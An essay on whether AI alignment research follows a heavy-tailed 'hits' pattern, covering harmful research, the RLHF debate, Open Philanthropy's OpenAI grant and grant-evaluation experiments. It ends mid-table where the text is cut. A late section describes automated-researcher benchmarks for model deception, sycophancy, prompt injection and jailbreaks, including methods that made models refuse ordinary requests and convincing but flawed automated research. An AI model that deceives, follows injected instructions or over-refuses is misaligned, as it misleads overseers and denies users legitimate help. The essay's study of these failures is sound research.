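One of Tomasik's examples is research on controlling very capable AI. He guessed that it received about $1 million a year in 2014, which made each additional dollar look extremely valuable. He expected that if the problem was real, mainstream researchers would eventually take it up, and the early work would become a tiny part of the total. In 2017 he added that this had largely come true. But he acknowledged that the early work might have brought the mainstream researchers in, in which case it was very valuable even if its technical results hardly mattered.

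*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, objects that indirect effects may multiply a charity's direct effect instead of adding to it. If a charity's impact is $I = DF$, where $D$ is its direct effect and $F$ is the multiplier, then

$$E[I] = E[D]\,E[F],$$

and a charity with 1,000 times the expected direct effect also has 1,000 times the expected impact. The post derives this from the linearity of expectations, but the step actually requires $D$ and $F$ to be uncorrelated. The conclusion also requires both charities to have the same expected multiplier. If a large direct effect attracts other donors, who would have paid for the work anyway, the multiplier for an extra donation will be smaller for the better charity, and Tomasik's conclusion may survive.

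Some data from global health support larger differences than Tomasik expects. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tested estimates for health programmes from the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a large reference work. A power law easily passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.79), although a lognormal also fitted well. But the estimates measure health effects and leave out most of the side effects that Tomasik thinks would narrow the gaps. They also concern treatments with measurable results, so they are weak evidence about research.

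Tomasik calls his arguments weak and offers no data for the factor of five. That factor is at least compatible with the finding by Sinatra and colleagues that physicists' papers differ much more in impact than physicists do. Alignment research could similarly produce a few enormous results even if the promising applications a funder sees differ only moderately. Hits would then be common enough to account for most of the total impact, but the funder could seldom tell in advance which projects would produce them, and would have little reason to pass over a solid project for one that merely sounds more ambitious.

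### Research that does harm

Tomasik adds that some charities have a negative expected impact. Unlike a venture investment, alignment research can leave the world worse off. A technique might make AI products more profitable and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. A test that misses deceptive behaviour might lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

*Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the usual reasons to expect a few enormously good projects are also reasons to expect a few enormously bad ones. Effective altruists often cite extreme successes, studies that find large differences between charities, and the lack of an efficient market that would remove those differences. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that history also contains extreme failures, and that nothing like a market reliably stops harmful projects.

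They also use the argument from multiplication. If many factors multiply to determine how much a project matters, its effect may be very large, but that effect could be good or bad. For example, a flawed safety method can spread to every large model as easily as a sound one.

Their "crowding out" argument applies even to a project that causes no direct damage, because someone who takes on an important problem may deter a more competent person from doing so. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If it stayed away, there is a 10% chance that a better team would step in, and that team would have a 50% chance of success. The problem would then have a 5% chance of being solved without the first team, so the first team's entry adds five percentage points. If the chance of the better team stepping in were 30%, the problem would have a 15% chance of being solved without the first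 team, and its entry would lower the chance of success by five points. The harm in this case is as large as the benefit the team hoped for, because the solution that may be lost is the same one the team hoped to find.

A heavy lower tail can cancel most of a project's expected value even when harm is unlikely. Imagine a type of research in which each project has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm:

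$$0.90 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1{,}000 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 9.$$

If a project has a 90% chance of a modest success worth 10, a 5% chance of a great success worth 1,000, and a 5% chance of great harm worth −1,000, its expected value is 9, because the great success and the great harm cancel. A funder who ignored the harm would put the expected value at 59. If the chance of great harm were 6% and the chance of a modest success 89%, the expected value would be −1.1, although 94% of projects would still do good. A funder would need a record of roughly 2,000 finished projects to tell a 5% chance of harm from a 6% chance with reasonable confidence.

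When both tails follow power laws with exponents of 1 or below, the expected value does not exist, because it would be one infinite quantity minus another. Real gains and losses have limits, so an expected value does exist in practice, but it depends on exactly where those limits lie.

Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that funders should judge a class of projects by its worst members as well as its best. They reject the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that the value of a class is approximately the value of its best member. They also point out that preventing a very harmful project can be one of the best things a person does. A researcher who persuades a colleague not to publish a dangerous method may therefore achieve more than a researcher who invents a useful method.

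Their arguments show that large harms are possible, but not that large harms are as likely as large benefits. Kokotajlo and Oprea concede that crowding out is perhaps less likely than ordinary success. Alignment researchers are trying to make AI safer, and if their intentions influence the results at all, large benefits should be more common than equally large harms. So a funder can reasonably expect alignment research to do good on average, though less good than its successes alone would suggest.

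Open Philanthropy accepts much of this reasoning. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* discusses "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000. This can put a grant below the foundation's minimum for good done per dollar. If the harm were 200 units, the expected benefit would be zero, even though success would be twice as likely as harm.

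A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible case helps with part of this problem, but it is less useful when the harm comes from the project's success, such as when a grantee promotes a policy that turns out to be bad.

Open Philanthropy found sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant does more good than harm, more often in AI policy than in technical alignment research. For instance, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or they might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation added that technical grants can raise similar doubts, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) soon became the most prominent example.

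### The dispute over human feedback

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against critics who think it did more harm than good. He saw RLHF as a first step and expected it to fail when people could no longer judge whether a model's actions were good. He wanted researchers to study solutions such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on costly human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later.

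Christiano says that building RLHF made those later problems worth discussing and possible to study. Debate and several other proposals use the same basic components, so researchers needed those components working before they could test the proposals. The work also taught alignment researchers how to turn an idea into a practical system, which he thinks they will need to do whatever methods they eventually use.

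His critics reply that RLHF made language models much easier to sell. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, became popular extremely quickly. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

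Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that simpler training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He also thought slowing AI progress by keeping models less useful would be unwise, because companies would later catch up in a sudden and more dangerous jump.

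Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their arguments suggested. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks. Habryka's was higher partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's estimate implies that it sped up very advanced AI by four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

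If powerful AI arrives 15 years after 2017, eight weeks is about 1% of the time available to prepare. If every week were equally valuable, starting on RLHF early would have been worthwhile as long as it made alignment research over the whole period just over 1% more productive. Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk. But he also expects most useful safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, and losing a week then would be more serious. Habryka's other worry, that ChatGPT drew more large and less careful companies into the race, is hard to measure in weeks.

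Evidence on how much RLHF improved the product is mixed. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Some commenters noted that the two models might differ in other ways, which would make it hard to attribute the improvement to RLHF.

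Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the simpler methods could not produce a commercially viable chatbot. Others thought Microsoft had done the simpler training badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did.

One commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. Companies care about preventing bad answers when they decide whether to release a product, because a few outrageous ones can cause a scandal. If the commenter is right, Christiano could be correct that RLHF improved quality only modestly, and Habryka that it had a large commercial effect. The safety benefit and the harm from faster commercial progress would then have the same cause, so it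 would have been hard to get one without the other.

Christiano also argued that someone would certainly have developed RLHF eventually, which reduces both the harm and the good that he and his colleagues could have done. If others would have built RLHF two years later, the early work gained two years for research on the problems that come after it. Christiano admits that much of this time may have been wasted. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with models about a hundredth the size of those they turned out to need, so researchers could have waited for larger models and worked on other approaches in the meantime. He considers this the best argument against the value of his work.

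He thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train large language models, not that they worked on RLHF. This kind of harm comes from skilled people helping to build the models on which they test their techniques, so a funder that considers only whether a particular technique is safe to publish would miss it.

The dispute also shows why separate estimates of impact can add up to more than the total impact. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, good computer chips and Google's decisions each received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the actual changes in AI investment. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders to exist, each founder's counterfactual effect is the company's full value, and the two effects add up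 to twice that value. A funder that adds up the counterfactual values of its hits can therefore count the same success several times.

RLHF is good evidence that a single piece of alignment research can have enormous influence. It is much weaker evidence that the value of such research has a heavy upper tail, because informed people still disagree about whether that influence was good.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

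In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that this exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended mainly on a partnership that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and a role in overseeing its safety work. The foundation said it was willing to spend a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

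The grant also involved the kind of conflict of interest that Karnofsky had defended a year earlier. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei, two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

OpenAI has since become very influential. It created a profit-making arm in 2019 and became a public benefit corporation in 2025, and by March 2026 its nonprofit parent's 26% stake was worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Critics say the company sped up AI development and left less time to prepare. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but said OpenAI had also done good things and set important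 precedents.

The grant may have made little difference to OpenAI's growth. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money, and thought it would most likely have raised its next round sooner. Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 300 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 95.1% to 96.4%. That increase of 1.3 percentage points is a small share of the credit or blame, but it could still outweigh the effect of most other grants if OpenAI's total effect on the world is large enough.

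The board seat is harder to assess. The first commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member makes. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly by the partnership, so the most important part of its bet has no clear result.

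## Judging research that has no exits or valuations

When another company buys a startup, investors learn what their stake was worth in dollars. The buyer has a reason to price the startup carefully, because it will lose money by overpaying. Since the returns are all in dollars, investors can add them up and work out what share came from the top 1% of investments. The sale also has a known date, so they can't keep treating a failure as a success that hasn't happened yet. Marks, which are estimates of what unsold companies are worth, are less reliable but still give investors a number for each company.

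Alignment research has no equivalent of exits or valuations. The natural measure would be how much a project reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can observe. The benefits may not appear until much more capable systems exist, so funders have no agreed date for declaring a project a failure. People who rate research also usually lose nothing if they are wrong.

### Checking old grants

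The simplest substitute is to go back and see what grantees did. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked 23 grants worth $803,650 in total. They came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's long-term future. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each of them on Google and two online forums, then compared the results with what he thought the fund could have expected:

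| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |

Eleven grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they had received 41% of the money. Sempere himself put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

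The table can't show whether he was right, because it fits almost any distribution of value. Suppose the six top-rated grants were worth 2 units each, the five that met expectations 1 unit each, the three that fell short half a unit each, and the three failures nothing. The most valuable grant would then account for 11% of the total value. If one of the six were worth 1,000 units, it would account for 98%, and the table would look the same. The most valuable grant could even be among the three that fell short, if the fund had expected 1,000 units from it and got 300.

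"Expected" is also ambiguous when tails are heavy. In a power law with an exponent of 1.3, about 85% of cases fall below the mean. If each grant's value followed that distribution, two or three of the 17 rated grants should have reached their expected value, but 11 were rated as doing so. The outcomes may have been less skewed than that, but more likely Sempere compared each project with its plan rather than with an average that includes rare, enormous successes.

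Sempere reviewed a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value depends mostly on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider social change, which is hard to measure. The increase in views could therefore be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

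Eleven of the 28 grants (39%), which received 48% of the money, also had no rating. They were the six with very little information and five others, worth $195,000, that Sempere left out because of possible conflicts of interest. If every grant was equally likely to be the best one, there is a 39% chance that the best one has no rating. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

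He published only two of the individual reviews, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk and because he considered his own judgements speculative. As a result, outsiders can't check most of the ratings.

Sempere did find that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Funders could use this to help predict who will carry out a plan, but not which plan will become a hit.

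### Asking researchers to compare

Measuring a tail requires numerical values rather than categories. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism community to value 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. Each researcher used an app that showed two documents at a time and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app's method of choosing pairs prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

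Sempere gave one document a value of 1 and calculated the others from chains of comparisons. In his example, one chain implies that a document is worth 60 times as much as the reference, another implies 20 times, and a direct comparison gives 25 times. He takes the geometric mean:

$$(60 \times 20 \times 25)^{1/3} \approx 31.$$

The researchers ranked the documents fairly similarly but disagreed about how much they differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), making the best document worth about 126,000 times as much as the worst. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

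Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring documents implied that one document was worth 400 times as much as another (2 × 100 × 2), but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet one of his ratios was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his comparisons were used to calculate it. The researchers spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant.

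Later that year, Sempere tried a more careful method on real grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He again used six researchers, at least four of whom had taken part in the earlier experiment. They estimated the ex post counterfactual value of nine grants, first with the comparison app and then with a tree of comparisons. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and each reference grant with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave most answers as ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

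The two methods often disagreed even when the same person used both. Five researchers used both methods on all nine grants, giving 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 pairs the ranges didn't overlap, so at least one range in each of those pairs was wrong. If every range had a 90% chance of being right, this would be expected in at most 20% of pairs, or nine of the 45. The ranges were therefore much too narrow for 90% confidence. Sempere also thought they were too narrow, although some people may have been estimating expected values instead of actual ones.

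After seeing both sets of results, the researchers gave a single best guess for each grant. Many of them assigned most of the value to one grant and almost none to several others. Sempere says the pattern resembles a power law but is a bit flatter. One researcher gave 71% of the value to a grant for GovAI's research on the global politics of AI at Oxford University, 21% to scholarships for two students, and about 8% to the other seven grants combined.

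By this researcher's figures, the top-ranked Oxford grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the second-ranked scholarships, but only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar. The Oxford grant was for $429,770, while Open Philanthropy estimated the scholarships at $159,000. Each was still at least 60 times as valuable per dollar as the other seven grants combined. Since the Oxford grant paid for policy research, the result is also weak evidence about technical alignment work.

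### Skewed grants or skewed beliefs

The raters' errors could produce a similar pattern even if all the grants were equally valuable. Suppose nine grants have the same value, and a rater's guess for each is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The most overestimated grant would then typically account for more than half of the estimated total. Errors of this size are plausible, since Yagudin's two answers about the same pair of documents differed by a factor of 12.

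If the errors were independent, different raters would tend to choose different favourites, so the similar rankings in the document experiment are some evidence of real differences. But Sempere chose very different documents, and it is easy to rank a founding work of information theory above a forum comment. The spread among those documents does not show how much the projects in a typical funding round differ.

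A rater's theory of how research produces value can also create a skew. In a comment on the document experiment, Leech explained how he could rate the book *Superintelligence* 11 orders of magnitude above a short wiki article. He multiplied three factors: the article had 100,000 times fewer readers, its subject was over 1,000 times less important, and it made 1,000 times fewer new points. If value rises only with the square root of each factor, the ratio falls to 5.5 orders of magnitude, close to Moorhouse's range for all 15 documents. Like the citation data, the experiment can't show which conversion is right.

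Linch Zhang, another rater, said he had very little intuition about the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply. He already believed that most impact is very heavy-tailed and depends on whether specific chains of events happen, so a skew in his ratings would not be independent evidence for that belief.

In the grant experiment, the researchers also discussed their disagreements for an hour and then gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. For the Oxford grant, all six final ranges included the values from 48 to 54, on a scale where the nine grants add up to roughly 100. One range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost anything, which makes the overlap less impressive. Sempere considers the agreement a weak but positive sign of accuracy. The researchers may have learned the same facts from each other, but they may also have yielded to social pressure.

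Discussion can remove errors that are peculiar to one person, but not errors that everyone shares. If the shared error has variance $s^2$ on a logarithmic scale and each person's own error has variance $p^2$, the average of $n$ people has an error variance of

$$s^2 + \frac{p^2}{n}.$$

If each kind of error is typically a factor of ten, one person's estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of 26, and the average of six people's estimates by a factor of 12. Averaging more estimates can't reduce the typical error below a factor of ten.

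Sempere's raters probably shared many errors. He chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and gave them all a briefing that included some of his own opinions. He suggests asking a separate group for its own estimates, which would be a better test than more discussion within the same group.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* drew a similar objection. One commenter said the answers implied that improving American AI policy by 5% was worth about as much as giving a good grantmaker another $8.1 million, or adding 13 technical AI academics. The commenter found this extremely implausible and thought the respondents greatly overrated the alignment community's importance relative to the US government.

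Discussion among evaluators may also work against unusual projects. A commenter on the document experiment cited research suggesting that evaluators who share their views can give more weight to one another's criticism than to one another's praise, which makes funding more conservative. Leech suggested using the ratings from before the discussion to allocate some of the money.

For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step by which a project might do good. For GovAI, he guessed that there was a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) before 2030. If so, he gave a 30% chance that it would come from Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the developer. He also guessed that GovAI had raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. GovAI's effect is the product of these numbers:

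$$0.12 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.0016,$$

or 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's own result was half as large, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52 points.

These results are no more precise than the direct comparisons, but other people can see how they were derived. The most important number is the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mainly on GovAI's Allan Dafoe having taken a senior post at DeepMind. Sempere admitted that the true figure might be below half a point. Using half a point would by itself cut the estimate by a factor of ten.

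### Citations, adoption and esteem

A funder can count citations instead of asking for opinions, but citations mainly measure attention. 80,000 Hours' *How to quantify research quality?* points out that bad research can be popular and persuasive, so the organisation began scoring the quality of its blog posts as well as tracking their influence. In alignment research, citation counts can miss work that appears only in blog posts or inside companies. A technique can also gain citations for being commercially useful, since engineers who use it to build better products will cite it too.

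Adoption by AI developers is more like an exit. It happens on a particular date, and a company's willingness to pay to add a technique to its training process is good evidence that the technique is useful. But the company may mainly want a better product, as the dispute over RLHF shows. Adoption is better evidence of a safety benefit when it has a drawback for the developer, as with a test that could delay a release.

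Outsiders can't always see what developers have adopted, because companies keep many details of their training private. Counting adoptions also undervalues research that shows a method to be unsafe, because if the research succeeds, developers will avoid the method rather than adopt it.

Most judgements of alignment research depend on what other researchers think. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, contrasts this with direct evaluation, in which people can see that research achieved its goal. For example, a new way of calculating orbits is good if it correctly predicts where satellites will go. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so Ruby argues that calling alignment research good is only a prediction that it will help. This applies even to successful experiments on today's models, because it is uncertain how relevant the results are to much more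 capable systems.

Ruby calls the alternative "eigen-evaluation", after the mathematics behind Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, researchers gain standing when other respected researchers approve of their work, and their own approval then counts for more. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of researcher $j$'s approval that goes to researcher $i$, the standings $r$ settle where

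$$r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j.$$

This process can make researchers look very unequal when their work is equally good. Suppose ten researchers read each other's work and find it all equally good, so each divides half of their approval evenly among the ten. They give the other half to whoever already has the highest standing. That person ends up with 55% of the total and the others with 5% each. A funder who used standing to measure value would wrongly count that person's work as a hit, because the extra approval came only from deference.

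Ruby thinks eigen-evaluation may be the best method available without direct feedback, but warns that it gets worse as people defer more to others instead of judging for themselves. Ruby also worries about newcomers, because an unknown researcher with a new theory of alignment has to persuade established researchers, whereas an unknown inventor can prove that a flying machine works by flying it. Agreement is better evidence when people have checked an argument themselves, so a funder should ask reviewers which parts they have checked.

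### Prizes and forecasts

Retroactive funding is meant to give such research a price. A funder promises to pay for successful research years later, when its value should be clearer. In the meantime, investors can support researchers in return for a share of any eventual payment. The research would then have a price in dollars and a payment date, and investors who chose badly would lose money.

The prizes would have to be large. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a project with a 5% chance of winning a prize in ten years, and wants an average return of 10% a year. The prize would have to be about $52 million. The investor would also have to trust the funder to pay it.

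A prize also postpones the problem of judging research but doesn't solve it. In ten years the judges will know more, including which techniques developers used and which ideas led nowhere. But if they still can't observe how much a project reduced the risk, investors will do best by predicting the judges' opinions. Prizes can't be negative, so they would also encourage investors to ignore possible harm.

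Sempere originally hoped that a trusted group would value past research and that forecasters would predict how the group would value new projects, so that funders could act on the predictions immediately. After the document experiment, he wanted to improve the valuations first. If a group's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, forecasters will partly be predicting noise.

Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Sempere estimated that the grant experiment took about three to five hours per grant, and that 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate 300 to 1,000 grants a year. A funder could save money by evaluating a random tenth of its grants, but it would have a 90% chance of missing the most valuable one.

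### Tasks with a score

Some alignment research has measurable results. Developers already use benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to measure failures such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used these benchmarks to compare many research ideas.

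Chen and colleagues gave ten such failures to automated researchers, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one by training a small language model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see the scores of earlier methods but not the test questions. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the small model's general abilities.

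For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}.$$

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

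Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. The human ideas covered seven failures, and for three of them no idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

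The six human ideas for reducing deception closed 20% of the gap on average. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 82% to 85% and did 20% better than the best human idea. The best human idea therefore closed roughly 62% to 71%, which is more than half of the combined score of all six.

This looks like a hits business on a small scale, but some of the inequality comes from the scoring. Each score is a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. A method that closes 50% on each benchmark scores 50%, although its ordinary average is slightly lower. The scoring also limits inequality at the top, because no method can close more than 100% of the gap. The best of the six human ideas could therefore be at most five times as good as the average.

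The agents' methods suggest that finding the very best idea may matter little on tasks like these. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different points in the rankings with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| Model tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
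|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The middle method improved results on this failure by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner, and did about as well as the winner on deception. A funder who missed the top half of these methods would have lost very little. The ranking leaves out methods that scored zero or failed the check on general abilities, so it shows only how the partly successful methods differed.

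Chen and colleagues caution that testing four methods for each of two failures isn't enough to show whether the benefits really level off. The benchmarks may not distinguish between methods that are already fairly good, or the small models may be unable to become much safer with so little training. In either case, larger differences could appear under other conditions.

High scores can also mislead. One team of agents tried to improve results on a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but it closed only 2% on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Some agents working on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, found methods that made the model refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap and those that passed closed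 29%, so a funder who looked only at the main score would have chosen methods that refused too much.

The check on general abilities was also fairly weak because it had so few test questions that a method would usually pass unless its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The reported methods reduced instruction-following for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the highest of 150 scores adds another bias. If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner's score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average.

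A more realistic test used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests for the ten failures. The released model, which had the full training, closed 72%. The full training may also have prevented failures that nobody measured, so the similar scores are not enough to conclude that the 2,400-example method was nearly as valuable.

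Where a reliable score exists, the counterfactual value of a single idea may be small. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. If agents can find an equally good method within a day, a grant for one more method adds little, and a funder may do more good by paying for a better benchmark. Anthropic says some failures are so rare or so new that they have no benchmark.

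A benchmark also holds constant many of the factors that might make research heavy-tailed. All the methods for reducing sycophancy address the same problem at the same time, so they don't differ in importance or timing. Their scores also don't depend on whether any developer adopts them. Research projects as a whole could therefore differ enormously, even though the differences between good methods are modest.

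Benchmarks help least with problems whose answers people can't reliably judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many such problems, and that automated research on them could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers might then be wrongly confident that a system was safe, and reviewers could mistake the research behind it for a hit until the system failed.

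## How many projects to fund

A funder that can't recognise hits in advance might back more projects to reduce its chance of missing one. Venture investors disagree about whether this works. Peter Thiel, the early Facebook investor, and Othman, a researcher at AngelList, both believe that a few winners earn most of the money. But Thiel advises investing in only seven or eight companies, each of which could return ten times its cost, while Othman argued that investors should buy the whole early-stage market.

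### Eight companies or the whole market

Thiel's rule, which Othman quotes, is to make only investments that could each return the whole fund. An investment must return eight times its cost to do this in a fund with eight equal stakes, and 100 times its cost in a fund with 100, so the rule practically requires a small portfolio.

Investing in only eight companies also requires skill in choosing them. In Correlation Ventures' data, about 4% of financings returned at least ten times their cost, so eight random picks would have only a 28% chance of including one that did. For an even chance, an investor would need to choose companies that each had an 8.3% probability of returning that much, about twice the usual rate. For a 90% chance, each company's probability would have to be 25%.

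Othman tested small portfolios by repeatedly drawing ten investments at random from the 1,808 AngelList deals he had used to estimate the tail exponent. He compared each portfolio's return with the market return, which is the return on equal stakes in all 1,808 deals. The market beat 66% of the portfolios before fees and 74% after fees. The most common result was a slight profit, well below the market return, because most portfolios contained none of the largest winners. The best of 50,000 portfolios typically returned about 19 times its cost.

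These percentages measure how often random portfolios trailed the market, but not by how much. Before fees, random portfolios earn the market return on average. If 66% of them fall below it, the other 34% must beat it by about twice as much, on average, as the 66% trail it. So the simulation shows that most investors with ten companies earn less than the market return, but it doesn't show that holding ten companies lowers the average return.

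Fees explain the rise from 66% to 74%. Othman assumed that fund managers take 10% of the capital and a fifth of the portfolio's overall profit, while AngelList takes a fifth of the profit on each successful deal. Larger portfolios had more similar returns, but the market still beat about three quarters of them after fees. It beat nearly all portfolios of more than 100 investments, because their returns before fees were so close to the market's that few exceeded it by enough to cover the management fee.

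The simulated managers also had no skill, so the result doesn't refute Thiel, who assumes that an investor can choose well. Othman reported in 2019 that fewer than 10% of seed investors would beat the index over ten years, even if they had some skill. His result depends on how much skill he gave the investors and on his model, in which returns on winning seed investments have an infinite mean.

### What happened to real investors

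Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, studied 10,665 real portfolios on AngelList. They counted every company that each investor had backed, directly or through a small fund, and compared annual returns above and below several cutoffs:

| Cutoff (companies) | Median annual return at or below the cutoff | Median annual return above it | Investors at or below it |
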